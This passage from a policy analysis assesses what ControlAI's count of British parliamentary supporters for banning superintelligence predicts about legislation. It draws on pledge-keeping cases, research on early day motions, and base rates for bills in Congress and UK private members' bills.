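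The rate also applies only to people who agreed to a meeting. Andrea reports that the campaign began with cold outreach to every British lawmaker. About one in fourteen of those ControlAI set out to contact signed. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are likely to be more curious about AI, or more worried about it, than those who ignore the email. The MPs who haven't yet agreed to a meeting are probably harder to persuade, so there is little reason to expect the 48.5% rate to hold for the whole Commons. If it did, briefing all 650 MPs would bring in about 315 of them, eleven short of a majority.

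lgonza credits the result to roughly three full-time policy advisers. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees over the period, and the others worked on things such as media coverage and the tools that constituents use to write to their MPs, which may also have helped. Even if the whole staff counts, it was a small team, and lgonza's claim that ControlAI recruits supporters cheaply is well founded.

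### Who signed

ControlAI and lgonza both accurately call the support cross-party, but the parties are very unevenly represented. The next table sorts the 44 MPs on the May list by the party they represented when elected in 2024.

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
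| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 |

The small parties in the bottom four rows won 20 seats, and 15 of those MPs signed. Of the 604 Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, 29 signed, or just under 5%. ControlAI had recruited every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024, so it can gain little more from those parties. Any large increase would have to come from the three largest parties.

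Most of the signatories have little formal power over what becomes law. By convention, ministers and government whips (the party managers) support government policy in public, so they are unlikely to sign a text that presses the government to act, and their absence from the list is weak evidence of what they think. The best-known signatories have mostly left high office. Viscount Camrose is a former AI minister, Lord Browne a former defence secretary, and Lord Butler a former head of the civil service. They no longer make government decisions, but they know how governments work and ministers would probably listen to them.

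Committee chairs have more influence than ordinary backbenchers but less than ministers. Bob Blackman, one of the three Conservatives, won the chair of the Backbench Business Committee in 2024. That committee can give MPs time for a debate, but not for a bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) identifies Chi Onwurah as chair of the Commons science and technology committee. She was not on the list in May. Her signature would have been more useful to a forecaster than those of several ordinary backbenchers, because her committee questions ministers about AI and can publish recommendations that the government must answer.

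The 44 members of the Lords in ControlAI's count matter mainly when a government bill is already under way. The Lords can amend the bill and send it back to the Commons, and ministers sometimes concede a point to save time, but the Commons can eventually overrule the Lords.

### What followed in Parliament

The main events of 2026 were these. None of them is enacted policy.

| Date | Event | Legal status |
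|---|---|---|
| January | Two House of Lords debates on superintelligence | None |
| 18 March | Alex Sobel proposes amendment NC12, the "kill switch" | The Commons passed the bill without it |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces a bill to ban superintelligence | A proposal, without government support |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to back the bill | None |
| 19 October | The government proposes its own AI amendment to the cyber bill | A proposal in a bill likely to pass |
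| 19 November | Ben Lake's Commons debate on regulating advanced AI | None |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham sets out four guardrails, a cabinet committee and a G20 compact | None |

Ministers gave no sign in the first half of the year that the AI bill they had promised was coming. When a member asked what progress the government had made on it and when it would appear, the government replied on 19 January that it "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ControlAI had more than 100 supporters by then. In July a peer raised AI legislation again, and the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That bill's stated aim was to help the country seize the opportunities of AI, which differs from regulating the most powerful systems because they are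 dangerous.

NC12 was the campaign's first attempt to change the text of a law. Ministers would have had to make regulations giving themselves the kill switch power before they could use it, and anyone using it would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. NC12 would also have required a report every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". Of the backers named in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, John McDonnell, Dawn Butler and Desmond Swayne had signed ControlAI's statement, but George Freeman, a former science minister, was not on the public list of signatories.

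The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June together with more than 40 other proposed changes to the bill. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on only three of these changes, and NC12 was not among them. The government won all three votes, the closest by 246 to 162. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote and did not include NC12.

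MPs never voted on NC12, so its 11 backers never had to choose between the amendment and their party's instructions, and nobody found out how many of the other MPs on the statement list would have joined them. An evaluator should record it as a failed amendment, but it doesn't measure how much support the idea had in the Commons.

The idea came up again in the Lords, which received the bill on 17 June. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed the statement, proposed emergency shutdown powers, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. Other peers proposed a single cyber regulator and statutory powers for the government's AI Security Institute. In October, the government was resisting the single regulator while adding 64 amendments of its own, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

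One of the government's additions deals directly with AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers planned to consult industry and set the details through later regulations. The amendment is much narrower than what ControlAI wants, and someone who followed only ControlAI's figures would probably have missed it. But it is the item in the table most likely to become law, because ministers proposed it in their own bill, which had already passed the Commons.

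### The ban and the government's refusal

In May 2026 ControlAI said on its campaign page that it had written a full draft bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. The page also invited MPs to "champion" a bill. ControlAI had therefore taken a draft to the government before any backbencher introduced one. The version ControlAI had published by late May would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems and create powers to monitor for them.

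Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. Figueiredo reported the government's refusal that day, before Sobel presented the bill. The letter to Burnham followed three days later, so it can't have contributed to the refusal, and it didn't reverse the decision.

The bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November, but the House does not appear to have debated it. Davies described Ben Lake's debate, held six days later, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which it would not have been if the bill had been debated at second reading.

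Even the claim to a "first" holds only for the main chamber, because MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lake, who also signed the statement, planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", regulate the most powerful systems and use the UK's G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

Burnham took up that last theme on 30 November. His four guardrails, as 10 Downing Street set them out, are:

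- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

He proposed to act through the G20 compact and technical standards from the AI Security Institute. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models. His request to companies is not binding regulation, and none of the four guardrails rules out building superintelligence.

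The September letter asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20 presidency. The government refused to support the bill. Burnham's compact partly matches the second request, although it concerns human control of AI rather than a ban.

### How support changed when the ask became a ban

The letter made a much harder request than the statement, which asks the government to keep a promise. The letter asked the prime minister to support a specific bill that his government had already rejected, so Labour signatories had to contradict their own ministers in public.

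If "more than 70" signatories means fewer than 80, at least 14 of the 93 Westminster members who had signed the statement by May did not sign the letter. The number is higher if some of the letter's signatories were not among those 93.

Stan mentions five of the letter's signatories: McDonnell, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, Lord Butler, and the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin. All except Benjamin were on the statement list in May, so at least one name seems to be new. The overlap suggests that many early supporters were willing to go further, but journalists name people readers will recognise, so these five aren't a reliable sample of the whole letter.

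A better measure would be the share of statement signatories who also signed the letter, which requires matching the full lists by name. Even then, someone might be missing from the letter because they oppose a ban, because they didn't see it in time, or because they joined Burnham's government in July and convention kept them from signing. An evaluator should count those new ministers separately, because they have gained influence over the law even though they didn't sign the letter.

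Support held up better than we would expect if most of the 93 had signed the statement only to be polite. In that case, far fewer than 70 would probably have signed a letter supporting a ban that the government opposed. The letter didn't oblige anyone to vote, though.

### ControlAI's case for counting supporters

ControlAI argues that informing lawmakers about the danger of superintelligence has to come first. Andrea holds that governments will have to commit money, political will and diplomatic influence to prevent superintelligence, and that they will do so only if the people in charge understand the danger and believe it is real. Very few did when the campaign began. By this account, many lawmakers had never heard of the risk before the meeting at which they decided to support the campaign.

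In the plan, laws come after enough decision-makers and voters are convinced. Governments can then prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate agreements modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons. A coalition of countries could enforce the agreements with inspections and sanctions. On this view, a count of British parliamentarians measures progress on the first stage, and the lack of a statute after two years is not surprising.

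The second part of the argument is that each new supporter makes the next one easier to win. In a reply to a reader under Andrea's post, the group explained that it wants to create *common knowledge*, meaning that people know about the risk and also know that others know. An MP may privately worry about AI but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A list that includes a former AI minister and several party colleagues makes it safer to speak. This is why ControlAI displays its supporters' names and faces instead of just reporting a total.

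Some of the 47 or so people who signed without a briefing changing their minds may have followed colleagues, which would fit this account. But if every signature made the next one easier, the number of new signatures per month should have risen, and it fell from about eight to about five. ControlAI could reply that the most receptive lawmakers signed first, or that its staff had moved on to the amendment and the bill. Both explanations are plausible, and publishing the date of each signature would help settle the question.

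ControlAI planned for 2026 to be the year for policy, so by its own timetable awareness should already have begun to produce results. So far this year there has been an amendment, a bill and a lot of attention, but no statute has been passed.

### The objection that ministers decide

Critics of the count can argue that ControlAI has recruited the wrong people. Backbenchers and peers seldom make law against the government's wishes, because the government controls the timetable and usually the votes. lgonza acknowledges that AI companies focus on ministers and senior officials, while ControlAI focuses on backbenchers and peers. If the government decides which laws pass, 125 signatures from outside it could barely change the chance of a law.

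The party figures support the objection. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats. If every party attended a vote in full, about 90 Labour MPs would have to side with a united opposition to defeat the government. The May list has 25 Labour MPs, and the statement they signed was a reminder of their own manifesto. An MP can sign the statement by sending an email, but one who rebels against party managers can lose a promotion or even their place in the parliamentary party.

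The reasons Burnham gave for his change of tone in November also had little to do with signatures. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said current safety techniques have "significant limitations". He also cited an AI-assisted attack on the welfare ministry the week before, and told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These developments could have moved him even if he had never heard of ControlAI.

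Parliament does influence the executive, and the objection is overstated if it assumes otherwise. Governments often give way before they lose a vote, and they choose ministers from among the parliamentarians ControlAI has been briefing. The campaign has also briefed the prime minister's office directly and given it a draft bill. When a crisis makes ministers want to legislate, a draft bill and a few dozen MPs who already understand it might affect what the law contains. This supports ControlAI's work, but the rise in the count from 110 to 125 gives a forecaster little reason to expect a law sooner.

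The most useful number for predicting a British law on superintelligence would be how many Labour MPs have said they would vote for a specific text against the government's instructions. ControlAI doesn't publish that figure, and NC12, which might have revealed it, never came to a vote.

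## Whether lawmakers act on what they sign

A lawmaker's signature can help produce a law only if the signer later votes accordingly and enough others do the same in a binding vote. A campaign can still be far short of a majority when every signatory votes as pledged. It can also lose after a majority has signed, because some signatories vote with their party instead.

### The tuition fees pledge

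Before the May 2010 British general election, the National Union of Students (NUS) asked candidates to sign a pledge "to vote against any increase in fees in the next parliament" and to press for a fairer system. Attwood (2010) reported in *Fees freeze promise* that more than 1,000 had signed by late April, including about 400 Liberal Democrats, 200 Labour candidates and 13 Conservatives. All 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed.

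No party won a majority, and the Liberal Democrats formed a coalition with the Conservatives. By September, a review of university finances looked likely to favour higher fees. Shackle (2010) pointed out in *Will this picture come back to haunt Nick Clegg?* how awkward this was for the party's leader, who had also signed the pledge. The coalition agreement allowed Liberal Democrat MPs to abstain, according to Times Higher Education's *Coalition survives Lib Dem backbench rebellion to carry fees vote in Commons* (2010), but abstaining would still have broken their pledge to vote against higher fees.

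On 9 December 2010 the Commons voted 323 to 302 to let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year. BBC News' *Tuition fees* reports that of the 57 signatories, 21 (37%) voted against the government, as they had promised, 28 voted with it, and 8 abstained or were away, including two at a climate summit in Mexico.

The increase passed only because lawmakers broke their promises. One of the 28 was a teller, who counts the votes and does not appear in the totals. If 11 of the other 27 had voted against the government, the increase would have failed by one vote.

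All the Liberal Democrat MPs had signed, so a signature did not help predict how any one of them would vote. Holding a government job was a better predictor, because ministers who vote against the government normally have to resign. Nick Clegg, by then deputy prime minister, and Vince Cable, the cabinet minister responsible for universities, both voted for the increase.

Signing the pledge did not predict whether nine Conservative MPs would oppose the increase. Three had signed, and New Statesman (2010) reported that none of them kept the promise. The other six had not signed but voted against the increase. One of the three signatories, Bob Blackman, is now on ControlAI's list.

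The pledge was easier for Labour's signatories to keep. They signed while Labour was in government, and 15 current and former ministers defied the party line to do so. Labour then lost power and opposed the increase, so its MPs could keep the pledge by voting with their party. We therefore can't tell from their votes whether the pledge influenced them.

### The Taxpayer Protection Pledge

Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, has asked American politicians to sign its Taxpayer Protection Pledge since the mid-1980s. *The “No New Taxes” Pledge* (Gale and Kelly, 2004) reproduces the version for Congress. Signatories promise to oppose any increase in marginal income tax rates, the rates on the last dollar earned, and any net cut in deductions and credits unless lower tax rates make up for it. The pledge doesn't cover payroll taxes or new taxes on energy, consumption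 or wealth, so a signatory could vote for a carbon tax without breaking it.

In June 2004, Gale and Kelly counted 258 members of Congress who had signed Americans for Tax Reform's pledge to oppose tax increases, all but four of them Republicans. Of the signatories who voted, at least 98% backed each of the tax cuts of 2001, 2002 and 2003. This is poor evidence that the pledge binds signatories, because the pledge doesn't require votes for tax cuts and Republicans already wanted them. Americans for Tax Reform describes signing as about as routine for a Republican as filing the paperwork to run, and when nearly everyone in a party signs, a signature mostly indicates party membership.

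Votes on higher taxes are a better test. In 2012 the Senate voted on the "Buffett Rule", a minimum tax of 30% on millionaires, which President Obama supported. WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012) reports that 41 of the 47 Republican senators had signed the pledge and that only one Republican voted for the tax, although seven in ten Americans favoured it. So at least 40 of the 41 signatories kept the pledge. But at least five of the six Republicans who hadn't signed didn't vote for the tax either, so party loyalty explains the result about as well as the pledge does.

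Signatories behaved differently in states where Republicans were in power and needed money. In 2015 the Kansas legislature, facing a $400 million budget shortfall, raised sales and cigarette taxes. Talking Points Memo reported that 15 of the 21 legislators who had signed the taxpayer pledge backed the deal or a version of it, and Americans for Tax Reform confirmed that the deal did not meet the pledge. In Arkansas, Conduit News (2019) tracked seven bills that it regarded as imposing taxes. Of 23 legislators who had signed a no-tax pledge, 21 voted for at least two of the bills.

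| Pledge and signatories | Position of their party | How many kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| NUS pledge, Liberal Democrat MPs, 2010 | In government | 21 of 57 |
| NUS pledge, Conservative MPs, 2010 | In government | 0 of 3 |
| Taxpayer pledge, Republican senators, 2012 | Opposed to the president | At least 40 of 41 |
| Taxpayer pledge, Kansas legislators, 2015 | In government | At most 6 of 21 |
| No-tax pledge, Arkansas legislators, 2019 | In government | 2 of 23 |

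Signatories mostly kept the promise when their party opposed the measure anyway, and mostly broke it when their party was governing and wanted the measure. These cases probably exaggerate how often lawmakers break pledges, since journalists and campaigners look for broken ones. Conduit News also belongs to a group that had opposed the Arkansas bills, and it chose which bills to count as taxes. Still, the pattern should worry ControlAI, because 25 of the 44 MPs on its list belong to the governing party, whose ministers oppose a ban on superintelligence.

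### What makes a pledge bind

A pledge is easier to enforce if it commits signatories to a specific vote. Anyone could read the voting list in December 2010 and see who had broken the NUS pledge. ControlAI's statement doesn't name a bill, so a signatory could have voted against the "kill switch" amendment without breaking a promise.

A signatory also needs to expect consequences for breaking the pledge. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling argue that voters help enforce pledges. In survey experiments discussed in The American Prospect (2012), they asked people to judge imaginary senators and found that those who advocated higher taxes lost significantly more support if they had earlier signed the taxpayer pledge. Even respondents who disagreed with the pledge punished a senator for breaking it. Signatories lost support even though the experiments paired the new taxes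 with spending cuts and put the money towards reducing the deficit. Tomz and Van Houweling concluded that a signatory would almost never gain votes by breaking the pledge.

The journalist Ezra Klein objected that these respondents knew almost nothing about the senators except the pledge. The experiment called them "Senator A" and "Senator B" and left out their parties. Real voters know a good deal about an incumbent, and might reelect a popular one despite a broken promise.

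Evidence that voters punish broken pledges is weaker from real elections than from experiments. *Asymmetric Accountability* also used survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, and found that governments often lose more from broken pledges than they gain from kept ones. But according to *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges*, earlier studies of real elections, each limited to a single economic pledge in one country or region, had not found that voters punish broken pledges. The Liberal Democrats fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next general election, in 2015, which would fit a severe penalty for the fees vote. But they had also spent five years in a government that many of their voters disliked, so it's hard to say how much of the loss came from fees.

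Even a large penalty from voters may come too late to affect how lawmakers vote. The Liberal Democrat MPs who supported higher tuition fees didn't face an election for more than four years, while a minister who rebelled would have lost the job that week.

Publicity makes voters more likely to notice. The British charity mySociety runs TheyWorkForYou, a website that shows how MPs vote. Its *New to TheyWorkForYou* (2025) announced that each MP's page would also list the early day motions and open letters they had signed. MPs in the same party mostly vote alike because of party instructions, and mySociety hopes that signatures will show where they disagree.

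A public list of signatories is useful only if the people on it accept that they are still bound. In 2011 Americans for Tax Reform counted 238 members of the House of Representatives as signatories, but several of them said they had refused to sign in their latest campaigns, according to Political Wire's *Lawmakers Publicly Disavow Tax Pledge* (2011). PBS NewsHour reports that the group considers the pledge binding for as long as a politician holds the office. Lawmakers who think an old promise has expired can't be relied on to keep it, so an evaluator should check when each person signed and whether they have reaffirmed the pledge since the last election.

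The taxpayer pledge has an advantage over campaigns for new laws because its supporters want to block tax increases. In 2004 the signatories were two votes short of a majority in the House and nine short in the Senate. Gale and Kelly point out that if they all kept their word, they could still prevent Congress from overriding a presidential veto of a tax increase. The signatories could not guarantee an extension of the temporary tax cuts, because that needed a new law. A campaign for AI regulation also needs a new law, so it has to recruit many more lawmakers than a campaign that only wants to block one.

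### Eight British campaigns compared

The most detailed attempt to put ControlAI's count in context is a 2026 comparison by lgonza and a co-author. They declare a conflict of interest because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and because ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft.

The comparison covers eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, scale and political setting. For each, it gives the number of people recruited, the time taken, the number of staff and any starting advantages, such as famous supporters or founders who already knew MPs. Every campaign except ControlAI's had at least one such advantage.

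ControlAI has recruited signatories relatively quickly, at roughly 94 a year, compared with about 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, and 45 for Zero Hour. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, gained 412 signatures in three and a half years, or about 118 a year. That period runs until its law passed, so it probably recruited faster than this figure suggests.

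It is less certain that ControlAI recruited more lawmakers per member of staff than Zero Hour. lgonza estimates that ControlAI recruited about 31 lawmakers a year for each person working on parliamentary advocacy. By the same estimates, Zero Hour had one or two people doing this work, so the equivalent figure is between 22 and 45, and the two campaigns may have been equally efficient.

lgonza doesn't rank the campaigns by what became law. The next table adds that result.

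| Campaign | Who signed up | Time | Law it asked for | Enacted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Binding climate targets | Yes, in 2008 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 1 year | A referendum on EU membership | Yes, in 2015 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | The Climate and Nature Bill | No |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80 now, over 130 at its peak | 15 years | None in particular | – |
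| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | None in particular | – |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | None in particular | – |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 1 year | None in particular | – |
| Results UK | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | None in particular | – |

Only three of the eight asked national lawmakers to back a particular law, and a law passed in two of those cases. Two in three is far too high to use as a base rate, because the sample favours well-known successes.

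The campaigns with 412 and 87 signatories got their laws and Zero Hour, with 246, didn't, so the number of signatories doesn't match the outcomes. Recruitment speed does, since Zero Hour was the slowest, and on that measure ControlAI looks more like the successful campaigns. But with only three campaigns, the one that failed would be the slowest by chance one time in three. A popular cause is also likely to recruit signatories quickly and to become law, whatever the campaign does.

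### The Big Ask, the People's Pledge and Zero Hour

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. An early day motion was signed by 412 MPs, 64% of the total. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a climate change bill in the Queen's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans for the session. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in November 2008. The Act was still in force in September 2026. That month, the Conservatives dropped a plan to call a vote on abolishing it, according to Heylings in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*.

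The Big Ask's support differed from Zero Hour's in more than size. w4mp's *Campaigning* describes an unwritten rule that ministers and government whips do not use early day motions. The Big Ask's signatories therefore made up a majority of the Commons without counting members of the government, so ministers could expect a climate bill to pass easily. Once ministers adopted the bill, the government could also use its control of the timetable to advance it.

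lgonza credits the Big Ask with producing the Act. It may have done, but most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and the Act passed with almost unanimous support from all parties. Some of the 412 may have signed because they could see which way their parties were moving.

The People's Pledge started in March 2011, chaired by John Mills, a wealthy Labour donor. Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and a poll before the launch had found 61% of the public in favour of a referendum on EU membership. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for one. They lost, but in 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum, and Parliament legislated for it in 2015 after the Conservatives won a majority.

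The rebellion by 81 MPs was probably more informative to a forecaster than the 87 signatures. A rebellion shows that MPs will accept a penalty for their position, and Cameron needed those MPs' support to govern. The pledge may have encouraged some of them, but many had wanted a referendum for years and would have pressed for one anyway.

Zero Hour's bill got further than most private members' bills. Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP, came third in the ballot, which secured her a proper debate on Friday 24 January 2025. To force a vote, a bill's supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate. Zero Hour had 191 MPs as declared supporters, nearly twice that number.

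Many of them did not use that strength. According to Zero Hour's *CAN Bill*, the threat of a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its MPs, held back Labour supporters. This is the campaign's own account, but it fits what happened to the fees pledge in 2010. After the government stopped the debate, the House postponed the bill to July 2025 and then to May 2026, and it lapsed when the session ended. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, did promise Savage that he would work with her on the bill's aims, "including for legislation".

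Some of the support remained. UK Parliament's database lists 106 signatures on an early day motion noting that the debate had stopped. But Zero Hour's *Join the climate and nature campaign* now promotes a different proposal, the Nature + National Security Bill.

### Research on early day motions

Political scientists have used early day motions to study MPs' opinions for more than 60 years, because party discipline makes ordinary votes a poor guide to what an MP thinks, but nobody instructs MPs to sign a motion. Franklin and Tappin (1977), in *Early Day Motions as Unobtrusive Measures of Backbench Opinion in Britain*, treated signatures as a substitute for the recorded votes that researchers use in the United States. Dan Bailey and Guy Nason, statisticians at the University of Bristol, later used signatures to examine how united the parties really were.

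The best evidence that signatures predict votes comes from Kellermann (2012). He estimated each MP's political position from the motions they had signed, allowing for the downsides of signing as well as the view it expresses. The estimates put the parties, and the members within them, in the expected order and predicted how MPs voted.

Kellermann's method uses many motions for each MP, whereas a campaign's supporter count uses one text. The political scientist Philip Cowley argues in The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* that MPs sign motions for all sorts of reasons, many of them trivial, so a single motion can be just noise even though thousands together are a signal. One reason, Kellermann (2013) argues in *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons*, is that motions let backbenchers build a reputation with their constituents, which matters most to MPs at risk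 of losing their seats. Such an MP may sign for voters to see, without planning to do anything more.

Predicting how an MP votes is also different from predicting whether a cause becomes law. Holden Bates (2026) lists the ten motions with the most signatures between 1989 and 2019, which offer a rough check on the second. The top motion, with 503 signatures, urged India and Pakistan to settle their differences peacefully, and two others concerned elections in Sierra Leone. British legislation could not have achieved the aims of those three. At least two of the ten match later laws. One was on warm homes and energy conservation, and Parliament passed an Act of that name in 2000. The other was a climate change motion with 416 signatures. Holden Bates dates it to the session before the Big Ask began, but it is probably the Big Ask motion, since a separate motion with 412 signatures would also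 have made the list.

These totals are a poor guide to the present. Cowley found that 452 motions passed 200 signatures between 1989 and 2019, about 15 a year, and that none has since. By recent standards, the 106 signatures on the motion about Zero Hour's bill are a lot.

Part of the reason may be that many MPs now refuse to sign any motion. In *MPs are Boycotting Early Day Motions*, Goodhind counted 257 MPs who neither proposed nor signed one between December 2019 and June 2023, and another 108 who signed no more than three. Some were ministers or others who by convention don't take part, but several backbenchers said on their websites that they considered the motions pointless. The lack of an MP's signature is therefore weak evidence that the MP opposes the cause.

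At the other extreme, some MPs sign almost everything. The average MP in Holden Bates's data signed 1,143 motions, and Jeremy Corbyn signed 19,460. Conservatives averaged 140 and Labour MPs 533, so a Conservative signature was much rarer. An evaluator can use this record to weigh the names on a campaign's list. John McDonnell, who signed ControlAI's statement and its letter calling for a ban, had signed 17,504 motions by 2019. Signatures from an MP who rarely signs anything would be stronger evidence that the campaign had changed that MP's mind.

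## Bills introduced and co-sponsors gained

Co-sponsoring a bill in Congress goes further than signing a motion as an MP, because the bill would be legally binding if it passed. But members introduce thousands of bills a year, and Congress enacts very few. How much a new bill or co-sponsor should change a forecast depends on how often similar bills fail.

### How often bills become law

Nay's study of the US Congress covered nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 became law. The share of bills enacted has fallen since then. The rows on recent Congresses count bills and joint resolutions, and the numbers introduced are rounded.

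| Bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2001–2015 | Nearly 70,000 | 2,513 | About 3.6% |
| US Congress, 2021–2022 | About 15,000 | 362 | About 2.4% |
| US Congress, 2023–2024 | About 16,500 | 274 | About 1.7% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% |

Each chamber of Congress numbers its bills in order. The bills to ban superintelligence, introduced in late September 2026, are S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, so the current Congress had received about 16,000 bills by then. Fewer than 2% will be enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes many more laws than the last one.

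Even 2% is probably too high a starting point for a bill that regulates a powerful industry. Many of the laws Congress passes rename post offices or make technical corrections, and hardly anyone opposes those.

A surge of AI bills doesn't raise the share that become law. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* described dozens of lawmakers promoting AI proposals in September 2026, but reported little indication that Congress would pass the first federal laws overseeing AI models. If the number of AI bills doubles and the number of AI laws stays the same, the average bill's chance of enactment halves.

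In the UK, nearly all government bills pass, and the chance of a private member's bill depends heavily on how it was introduced:

- *Ballot*: 20 MPs win a draw at the start of the session, and the top seven can normally expect a proper debate.
- *Ten Minute Rule*: MPs introduce several dozen of these bills in a typical session, and usually no more than one or two become law.
- *Presentation*: an MP introduces a bill without a speech or a vote, and it waits behind the ballot bills.
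- *Lords*: a peer introduces a bill in the House of Lords. If it passes there, it needs an MP to take it up and find time for it in the Commons.

Parliament passed 24 private members' bills in the 2022–23 session, an unusually high number, and most came from the ballot. The bills that pass are often small measures that ministers support and civil servants have helped to draft. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence used the Ten Minute Rule, so it was already very unlikely to pass before the government refused to support it.

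American states enact a much larger share of their AI bills. The table's 2025 figures come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A large number of state bills helps CCIA's case for having federal law override state AI laws, but that doesn't make the count wrong.

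The 11.6% rate covers all AI bills, so it isn't a base rate for frontier safety bills. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws. Even if all three had been enacted in 2025, they would have made up about 2% of that year's 131 state AI laws. Calculating a base rate for frontier safety bills would also require counting the ones that failed.

One of those failures was Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican-controlled legislature, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 to oppose the bill, which died in the Senate. In Connecticut, CCIA asked the governor to veto a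 broad AI bill that year, but he signed it. Both bills would have added equally to a count of bills introduced, though two cases can't show how much outside opposition matters in general.

### What counts as one bill

Even the date a bill was introduced can be easy to get wrong. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence. Sanders said in a statement from his office, "I am introducing legislation", and MeriTalk reported that he had introduced it that day and that Casar had signed on as a sponsor. But on 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed the ban among bills announced but not formally introduced. The Senate bill was introduced on 23 September and the House bill a day later.

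A campaign that recorded the announcement as a bill would have been 20 days early.

The proposal also seems to have narrowed in those 20 days. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard, the introduced bills define it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. If The Standard's paraphrase is accurate, anyone who endorsed the ban on 4 September supported a broader one than Congress received.

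Lawmakers can also split a proposal into many bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. They divided it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject, because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

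Splitting the draft was a sensible way to get it through the committees, but it turned one proposal into 11 "bills introduced" and many committee approvals without adding any policy. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December, which would reduce the count to one just as the proposal got closer to becoming law.

The reverse happened with the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced in April. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it combines more than 20 earlier proposals in one bill. Evaluators comparing one year with another should therefore count distinct proposals instead of bills.

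### What co-sponsors tell a forecaster

Co-sponsoring a bill requires little of legislators. They need not have worked on it, and they can add their names knowing that the committee chair will never allow a vote. Political scientists have therefore asked why members bother to co-sponsor and whether anyone in Congress notices.

In their 1996 article *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel tested two explanations for why members of Congress co-sponsor bills. Members might do it to show voters where they stand, or to tell colleagues something about the bill before those colleagues have made up their minds. These explanations lead to different predictions about who signs early and who signs late, so Kessler and Krehbiel studied when members signed as well as who signed. The timing fitted signals to colleagues better than appeals to voters.

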